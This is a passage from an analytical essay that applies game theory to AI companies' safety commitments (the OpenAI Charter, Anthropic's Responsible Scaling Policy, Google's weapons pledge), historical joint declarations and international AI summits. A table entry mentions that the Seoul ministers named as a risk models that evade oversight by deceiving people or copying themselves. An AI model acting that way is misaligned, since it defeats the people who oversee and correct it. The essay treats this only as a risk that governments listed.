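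Balliet found that face-to-face discussion increased cooperation much more than written messages did, with effect sizes of 1.21 and 0.46. An effect of 0.46 means that the average participant who could send written messages cooperated more than about 68% of those who couldn't communicate. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later meta-analysis of six decades of experiments, found that communication and sanctions strengthened cooperation more than the other features it examined. It also found more cooperation where interests conflicted less.

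These findings are compatible with the theory if people dislike breaking their word. In the business partners' game, a partner gains only 1 by slacking while the other works. If breaking a promise to a hard-working partner feels as bad as losing 2, a partner does best to work hard when the other does, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people play the prisoner's dilemma roughly this way when the stakes are moderate.

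It would be unwise to count on this effect between AI developers. It is smaller for written messages, which is what their texts are. The students in the experiments also gave up only a few euros and had no shareholders to answer to, while a chief executive's discomfort at breaking a promise would have to outweigh billions of dollars. However, the heads of these companies meet and deal with each other repeatedly, unlike Charness's anonymous players. If the laboratory results carry over at all, what the executives tell each other in person probably matters more than what they publish.

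### Words that each side reads its own way

In the regulator's example, "broadly safe" is a broad claim, but both sides know which values it covers. Strategic texts are often vague in a different way, using a word that means one thing to the author and another to the reader. "Value-aligned" in OpenAI's assist clause may be such a word.

Co-signatories have a reason to write vaguely when their interests diverge. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a plan to go to their own favourite, they still haven't settled where to meet. Two developers have the same problem if both want a common safety test but each prefers the one its own models pass. They can keep arguing, though Farrell and Rabin warn that such disputes can use up much of the gain from agreeing. Or they can sign a sentence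 about "appropriate testing", which lets each developer use its own test.

Vague wording can leave the parties worse off than having no text. Suppose two developers promise to hold back any model that is "seriously dangerous". The first takes this to mean at least a 10% chance of major harm, and the second takes it to mean at least 1%. If the first releases a model that it puts at 5%, the second will think the promise has been broken and stop keeping its own, even though neither has lied.

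In the stag hunt, even a small chance of misunderstanding can prevent cooperation. A hunter needs to be at least 87.5% sure that the other will hunt the stag. If the other is honest but there is a 20% chance that they understood the plan differently, the hunter can be only 80% sure, and hunting rabbits is the better choice. Defining the word would remove the doubt, but it would also reopen the argument that the parties avoided by leaving it undefined.

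### Several audiences for one text

An author may be more honest when writing for several audiences at once than when addressing each one separately. Suppose a developer is by inclination either fast or careful. Investors' belief that it is fast is worth 6 to a fast developer but only 3 to a careful one, because the careful one would later disappoint them. The regulator's belief that it is careful is worth 4 to either type.

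In private, both kinds of developer would tell investors they are fast and the regulator they are careful, so neither audience would learn anything. A public text reaches both audiences, so the developer has to choose one claim, and each kind does better by telling the truth. The fast developer gains 6 rather than 4 by writing that it is fast, and the careful one gains 4 rather than 3 by writing that it is careful.

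Vague wording undoes this. If the developer writes that it will move "quickly and responsibly", and investors notice only "quickly" while the regulator notices only "responsibly", both will reward it. Both kinds of developer would then publish the same sentence, so even attentive readers could not tell from it which kind they were dealing with.

An extra audience can also make an otherwise candid author withhold information. For example, a company may find a weakness in its model's safeguards that safety researchers could help to repair. If their help is worth 2 units to the company, it would gladly tell them in private. But if customers and hackers can read the same text, and disclosure does the company 5 units of harm, it will probably publish a sentence about "ongoing challenges" instead. The text is uninformative because of these other readers, even though the company and the researchers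 have no conflict of interest.

Farrell and Rabin observe that a mediator can help with such problems by collecting information from each party and passing on only part of it. An outside evaluator bound by confidentiality could do this, telling the researchers about the weakness and telling the public only whether the company had repaired it.

### Which game AI development resembles

A text could help AI developers or governments considerably in a stag hunt, but much less in a prisoner's dilemma. Root derives his prediction of mutual sabotage from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, then repeated rounds, then the chance of a pre-emptive strike, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete. Only the shared risks he adds last,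 such as misuse and misaligned AI, could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

Repeated rounds normally discourage cheating because it can be punished later, but here, as in a deal to delay AGI, there may be too little time left to punish it. In RAND's earlier prisoner's-dilemma model of the race, the game ends when AGI arrives.

That model also shows exactly where one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or to accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the country that held back still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost *c* from the added danger. Accelerating while the other holds back brings an extra

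G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

before subtracting the danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is greater than *c*. If *G* is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, *G* is 12.

| | Shared danger *c* = 8 | Shared danger *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for that country, 50 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
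| Both accelerate | 62 each | 50 each |

Both columns have the same prize and the same odds of winning it, but the danger, *c*, differs. When *c* is 20, neither country wants to accelerate alone, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Given these payoffs, the required confidence is *G*/*c*, which is 12/20, or 60%. If *c* were 40, it would be 30%. When *c* is below *G*, the required confidence is above 100%, so no promise could be convincing enough.

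In a version where AGI might arrive in any of many rounds, the countries also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If both countries settle on one course until then, holding back is stable when

[h / (1 − h)] × (G − c) < C − F,

where *C* is what a country earns per round while both hold back and *F* what it earns by accelerating alone. With c = 8, the left-hand side is about 0.4 if the chance per round is 10%, but 4 if it is 50%. A small commercial advantage from restraint could therefore keep the peace while AGI is distant and fail to do so when it is near. It is doubtful that such an advantage exists, because the country that accelerates usually attracts the customers.

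Each government's choice therefore depends on its beliefs about *c*. RAND assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs, and lists this among the model's limitations. Suppose both governments put the danger at 20, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other agrees and will hold back. Each needs to be 60% confident of the other's restraint before holding back itself, so both accelerate, even though they share the same fear and would have preferred restraint.

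A government that was not deeply worried could still say in a joint text that it was. If it put the danger at 8 and meant to accelerate, it would get 74 if its rival held back and 62 if it didn't, so it would make the same declaration as a worried government, and the declaration therefore fails the self-signalling test. Charness's experiment gives some reason to hope that two frightened governments would believe each other anyway, but his players could all see the payoffs and knew they were in a stag hunt. RAND concludes that the countries need ways to establish common knowledge of the risks and to verify that both are holding back. Test results that both governments can examine would do more to establish that knowledge than a sentence describing their concern.

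Specialists don't agree on the size of the danger either. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps discusses how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. RAND counts instability between great powers as part of *c*, so if Kreps is right, *c* is lower than most advocates of restraint suppose. If *c* were negative, both countries would do best to race, though RAND considers this implausible. A government that believed *c* was negative would have no reason to sign a promise of restraint, except to persuade its rival to keep one.

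## How AI companies' texts changed as competition grew

If competition makes a company's interests diverge from its readers', later versions of its texts should promise less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all rewritten theirs, and the old wording is still available, so anyone can compare the versions. The motives are harder to work out, because a company may delete a promise either because it has learned something or because it no longer has the courage to keep it.

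### The Charter and "Our principles"

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published on 26 April, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The text is more than twice as long as the 2018 Charter, but the term AGI appears only twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter. This count slightly exaggerates the change, because Altman also writes about "truly general AI" and superintelligence.

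OpenAI may have dropped the assist clause because its view of what could go wrong changed. In the Charter, OpenAI feared a late race that left no time for precautions. Altman's main fear in 2026 is that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Altman wrote on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. If he is right, helping one leading project reach AGI could make matters worse. Altman doesn't use this argument to justify dropping the clause, though it would be a respectable one.

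The clause has no counterpart in the new text. The closest thing is a sentence about working with others.

| | Assist clause, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "we commit" | "We expect" |
| Condition | A careful rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems |
| Partners | That rival | Governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
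| What OpenAI gives up | Competing with the rival | Unclear, perhaps further work until the problems are solved |

The new sentence is much weaker because it states an expectation, which nobody can break. It is broader in one respect, though, since it could apply while OpenAI is ahead, when the assist clause had no effect.

Altman also leaves out OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and the claim that it must be at the cutting edge. He arguably goes further than the Charter on power, since he wants democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, to settle key decisions about AI. He also commits OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", a commitment the Charter lacked.

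He never mentions the Charter, though, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Desmarais writes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project, but that goes beyond anything OpenAI has announced. An employee checking whether the assist clause still applied would find it in the Charter but not in the newer text.

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways in which the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. The clause had meanwhile become far more expensive to honour than in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders. By April 2026, according to Desmarais, Anthropic's valuation of $800 billion matched OpenAI's, so OpenAI had at least one rival that might have asked for its help.

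### Six wordings of one mission

American charities must describe their mission in their tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the descriptions from each of OpenAI's returns.

| Tax years | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity "as a whole", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
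| 2018–2019 | No more promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | No more "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI, and develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022–2023 | Build AI that "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

Until 2023, every version described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, is a single sentence without that phrase or any mention of safety.

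The missing "safely" drew the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, who thinks OpenAI now puts profit above the safety of its products and that its boards will be hard to hold to account. The word first appeared in 2022, not in every earlier filing as Gioino's article claims, although the filings had mentioned safe AI from the start. The 2024 mission statement repeats the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter almost word for word. OpenAI says it changed its wording and approach to serve the same goal.

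The removal of the phrase about financial return seems more telling. The phrase had been an odd description of OpenAI since 2019, when the company first took investors' money, so the text changed several years after the company's conduct did. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would have turned into debt unless it restructured. By the time the new wording appeared, the company had abolished the caps on investors' returns, and repeating the old phrase to the tax authority would have been plainly untrue.

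### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a technical safety policy, but its first version, of September 2023, contained one of the clearest trigger clauses any AI company had written. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired dangerous abilities with the safeguards a company needs before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Under the trigger clause, Anthropic would pause if it could build more capable models faster than it could put the safeguards in place.

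People have since disagreed about how firm Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training was. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has also called the commitment implied. But the 2023 policy says "We commit to pause training", which leaves little to infer. In a footnote, Anthropic added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

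Anthropic widened the escape clause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between the first and second versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still opened the 2025 version by calling the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took that at face value, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

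Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Anthropic's safeguards fall short and… | 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
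| it has a clear lead | Pause | Pause | Delay until it is safe or the lead is gone |
| all close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| a close competitor is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes a race, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. The middle row will rarely apply, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor. If each of four competitors has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

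Anthropic now states more exactly than before when it will delay, although cheap-talk models predict vagueness. Under the new terms, it will delay less often. In exchange, it promised Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public Roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding. It also promised to keep its existing protections.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post about the new version. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Third,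 a single company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels. RAND had judged the strictest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

The policy itself also argues that if Anthropic paused while careless developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on how much risk Anthropic's own models add and how much the pause would raise the risk from its competitors' models. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and its competitors' models add 6. A pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the competitors' contribution by more than 2 points, or a third. A company could believe that only if it had a strong influence on its competitors' safeguards. Anthropic put no figure on either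 quantity, and it has an obvious interest in rating its influence highly.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, as a reader familiar with time inconsistency would have predicted. Williams and Freund are less critical. They were dismayed at first, but they had never thought an actual pause likely, and they concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They add that the old rule gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

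Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, because the old policy changed Anthropic's behavior. Anthropic says it built its filters for chemical and biological weapons content to comply with the policy, and activated the required safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic.

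### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven AI principles and a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would still do other military work, including in cybersecurity and training.

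That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may have cited its principles only as a dignified way to leave a contest it was likely to lose.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of AI applications it would not pursue, and instead promised human oversight and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". An engineer could cite the old wording to object to a particular product. The new wording requires a judgement about what oversight is appropriate, which managers will usually make.

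James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of Google's senior leaders, attributed the change to a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. Google's commercial rivals had moved first. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and both it and Anthropic had found defence partners by the end of that year. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is less than a thousandth of Google's annual revenue, so good relations with a government that regulates the company and buys much else probably mattered more to it than the contract.

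### Competition, learning and legal risk

All three companies say they learned something, and in part they clearly did. Altman's example is GPT-2, a language model whose release OpenAI delayed in 2019 over fears he now calls misplaced. He says the episode taught OpenAI to release models step by step and watch what happens. But a false alarm about a weak model is little help in deciding whether to stop competing with a rival close to AGI.

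Lessons should lead a company to make some promises stricter and others looser. Two of Anthropic's revisions made its promises looser. In its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished some tests three days late and that others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

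Anthropic's procedures became stricter. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that also elects some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic has mostly kept or expanded its promises to publish and consult, but it has scaled back promises that could make it fall behind competitors. OpenAI's texts have changed in much the same way. Learning from experience doesn't fully explain this pattern.

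Anthropic openly blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation for this change in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Google DeepMind had already written in its safety framework in February 2025 that its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right in its own framework to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

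Changes of leadership explain less of the shift in these texts than competition does. Pichai ran Google in both 2018 and 2025, and Amodei has led Anthropic throughout. OpenAI is a partial exception. Several people who worked there when it published the Charter later left to found Anthropic, and most of the board members who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats. "Our principles" bears only Altman's name, whereas OpenAI said many people inside and outside the organisation had contributed to the Charter.

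The timing of some changes suggests that legal risk may have played a part. Altman's text came out around the time the trial in Musk's lawsuit began. Because OpenAI was accused of abandoning its founding purpose, it had good reason to repeat its mission and avoid announcing that it was retiring the Charter, which could explain why Altman doesn't mention the Charter. California's SB 53 took effect less than two months before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic now meets its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so it can change its voluntary policy more freely. But the law's penalties are too small to be a strong motive for a company of Anthropic's size, and neither company has given legal risk as a reason.

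Anthropic probably did not withdraw its promise to pause because of pressure from the Pentagon, although the dates coincide. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic released version 3.0, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Those limits belong to a different policy, however, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the new Roadmap's goals to 19 February, five days before the ultimatum. Anthropic then refused Hegseth's demand. The government labelled it a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. The promise to pause had not yet required any sacrifice from Anthropic when it was withdrawn.

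### Delays that no text required

Companies paused more in 2026, after they had stopped promising to, so competition does not explain everything. OpenAI halted training twice, although neither the Charter nor "Our principles" obliged it to, and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that, besides delaying training, Anthropic postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Scripps News reports that Amodei described the delays as costly.

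The policy may have contributed to the delay without requiring it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report and other material, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. By 10 November, Anthropic had also changed its investor filing from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it. Under version 3.0, a company at that threshold has to improve its security, log its development work and examine its models for signs of bad intentions, but it doesn't have to stop. The promise to delay when clearly ahead hardly applied either, since Amodei says the leading companies are close together.

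If Techkoll's account is right, it gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives. In February, under the old rules, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that the possibility was increasingly difficult to rule out. Nine months later, under new rules that did not require a pause, it told investors that it had crossed a higher threshold. Its models had also improved considerably in the meantime, so the rule change does not fully explain why the company was more candid.

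These delays don't show that written promises are unnecessary. OpenAI acted after embarrassing break-ins, and Anthropic chose the length of its own delay and can end it at any time. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but every company has that freedom. Amodei himself thinks voluntary commitments aren't enough and wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait voluntarily. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer he would accept waiting if his competitors had to wait too.

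### Scoring voluntary commitments

These cases come from three companies that attract unusual attention. A broader test is possible because 16 companies made the same eight commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those commitments.

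OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

The scores measure fairly well whether an outsider could tell that a company had kept its word, and on security an outsider usually couldn't. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but said nothing about it. The method can also give too high a score to a company that writes detailed reports about mediocre safeguards. The scores cover a single period, so they can't show whether compliance fell as competition grew.

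A score based on one set of commitments also leaves out promises made elsewhere. In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team after ten months. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said his staff had struggled to get computing power. The pledge appeared in neither the Charter nor the White House text, so OpenAI could abandon it without revising either.

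## Joint texts signed by rival states

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each rewrite their own promises without asking anyone. A government can't rewrite a joint text alone, but it can later interpret the words its own way. Leaders did this with three well-known agreements of the last century, none of which was a treaty.

### Two readings of the Atlantic Charter

In August 1941, four months before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met on warships off Newfoundland and issued a press statement listing eight aims for the peace. In the third, they promised to respect "the right of all peoples" to choose their form of government and hoped to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force.

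Churchill and Roosevelt were allies, but they disagreed about how the Atlantic Charter applied to the British Empire. Churchill told Parliament in September 1941 that they had been thinking mainly of the countries under Nazi rule, and that self-government in the empire was a separate matter. Roosevelt said in a radio talk the following February that the Charter applied to the whole world. They probably could not have published its third point, on the right of "all peoples" to choose their form of government, if they had first had to agree on whether that included Indians.

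Britain and the United States handled trade more openly. Britain gave tariff preferences to its empire, so Churchill insisted on adding "with due respect for their existing obligations" to the point about access to trade. American officials disliked this exception, but both sides knew what it meant.

People under colonial rule adopted Roosevelt's reading of the Atlantic Charter. In 1943 the African National Congress applied each of its points to Africans in *Africans' Claims in South Africa*. Churchill didn't have to answer them, because he and Roosevelt had set no date for reviewing what either had done. Britain left India in 1947, but the cost of the war and Indian resistance are probably enough to explain that without the Charter.

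### What Nixon and Brezhnev left unsettled

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement in Moscow on 29 May 1972. They promised restraint, accepted "peaceful coexistence" as the basis of US-Soviet relations, and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at the other country's expense was inconsistent with these aims.

In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence meant avoiding war with the West while continuing to support revolutionary movements elsewhere. American officials hoped it meant the Soviet Union would stop exploiting conflicts in poorer countries. In his 1983 book *Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry*, the political scientist Alexander George judged that the two governments had hidden this disagreement instead of resolving it.

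The disagreement became clear within 18 months. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and many Americans thought Moscow should have warned them. Later that month, Brezhnev suggested he might send troops to the region without the United States, which put its forces on alert worldwide. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and helped Cuban troops get there. American leaders called this a breach of détente, though they were secretly arming the other side. Soviet leaders complained that the United States was shutting them out of Middle East diplomacy. Each government could accuse the other of seeking unilateral advantage, and neither had to accept the other's definition of the term.

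Four days before the Basic Principles, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a more mundane text, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, not simulate attacks, and use agreed signals. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less common. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident, and a captain could tell when another ship had come too close.

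### How dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five countries, including the United States, Canada and nearly all of those in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and Western European governments wanted promises on human rights and freer movement. They put both into one non-binding document. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that some Soviet leaders worried about the human-rights passages. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that they would still control what happened inside the Soviet Union.

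In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which documented Soviet violations of the Helsinki Final Act and sent its reports to the other signatories. Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Final Act in Charter 77, their manifesto of January 1977. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and in 1978 Americans founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch.

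The signatories at Helsinki disagreed at least as much as Nixon and Brezhnev had, but people outside the governments could use this text against them, for several reasons. Some promises were specific enough to check, such as those on letting families reunite across borders. The signatories had agreed to publish the whole text at home, so Soviet citizens could read it in *Pravda*. They had also agreed to meet again, first in Belgrade in 1977 and later in Madrid and Vienna, where Western diplomats raised individual prisoners' cases. The Soviet Union couldn't easily renounce the human-rights passages without weakening those on borders, which it valued.

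None of this protected the dissidents at the time. A Soviet court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile, and by 1982 arrests and emigration had forced his group to disband. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act nevertheless helped to end communist rule in Europe. That is plausible, but any explanation would also have to include economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the Final Act.

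### Four AI summits

Governments have issued a joint text at each of the main international AI summits since 2023. They issued more than one at Seoul, where the ministers' statement contained the most detail on risks.

| Summit | Signatories | Risks named | Actions promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Catastrophic" harm, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Identify shared risks, support joint research, meet again |
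| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India, without the US and UK | Concentrated markets, false information, digital divides, energy use | Set up a platform for public-interest AI, study effects on jobs and energy |
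| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 at first, including the US, UK and China | Security and energy demand, in general terms | Share tools, research and training through voluntary platforms |

Coverage of severe dangers in the joint texts shrank only after Seoul. The growing number of signatories is an obvious possible cause, because each additional government can object to a clause. If each signatory independently had a 2% chance of vetoing a given sentence, the sentence would have a 0.98²⁹ ≈ 56% chance of surviving with 29 signatories, but only a 17% chance with 88.

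The record doesn't fit this explanation very well. The declaration national leaders signed at Seoul had only 11 signatories, yet it was less specific about dangers than the ministers' statement, which had 28. China's presence doesn't explain the vaguer language either, since China had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

Changed interests are a better explanation. Britain called its summit the AI Safety Summit, France chose AI Action Summit, and India chose AI Impact Summit. France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to get access to the technology. The American government had also changed, and in Paris Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. But the hosts, members and governments all changed at about the same time, and four summits are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

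The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. British officials thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address national security enough, while Vance warned against excessive regulation. A year later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States was still able to endorse the summit's declaration afterward because the text imposed no governance on anyone.

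A joint text that says little about catastrophe can still include something its signatories want. A government without a large data centre, for example, may care more about shared computing power than about self-copying models. The stronger complaint is that the specific promises didn't last. The Seoul ministers were supposed to have proposals for risk thresholds ready to discuss by the Paris summit, but the Paris signatories agreed on none. Bletchley did produce a lasting international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with full editions in 2025 and 2026. Governments could support the report without agreeing on any policy.

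### The nuclear sentence of 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they reached a shorter, more specific agreement that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this point in their accounts of the meeting.

The two governments didn't define control. A president with a few minutes to respond to a reported missile launch and only an AI system's assessment to go on would still formally make the decision. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to see how much the software does. As far as anyone knows, neither was planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so neither had to give anything up to agree to the sentence.

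The sentence could still help by reassuring each side about the other. A general who suspects that the enemy has automated its response will want to respond faster too, and software is the quickest way to do that. If both sides believe the sentence, neither has this reason to automate. It would therefore help most in a crisis, although that is also when each side has the most reason to doubt it.

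### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks on AI safety. The first session took place in the United States that September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the presidents met in Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

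The United States and China published separate accounts of their talks, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents them side by side. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and wrote "in November 2026". The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Three days after the Chinese statement, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still used "AI".

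The difference between the two names matters less than it would between researchers, because American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. The difference could cause trouble later if either government wanted to argue that the channel does not cover an incident with an ordinary model.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the talks to cover exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet again.

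They met there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the 2024 sentence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In Global Times' account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke only of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control.

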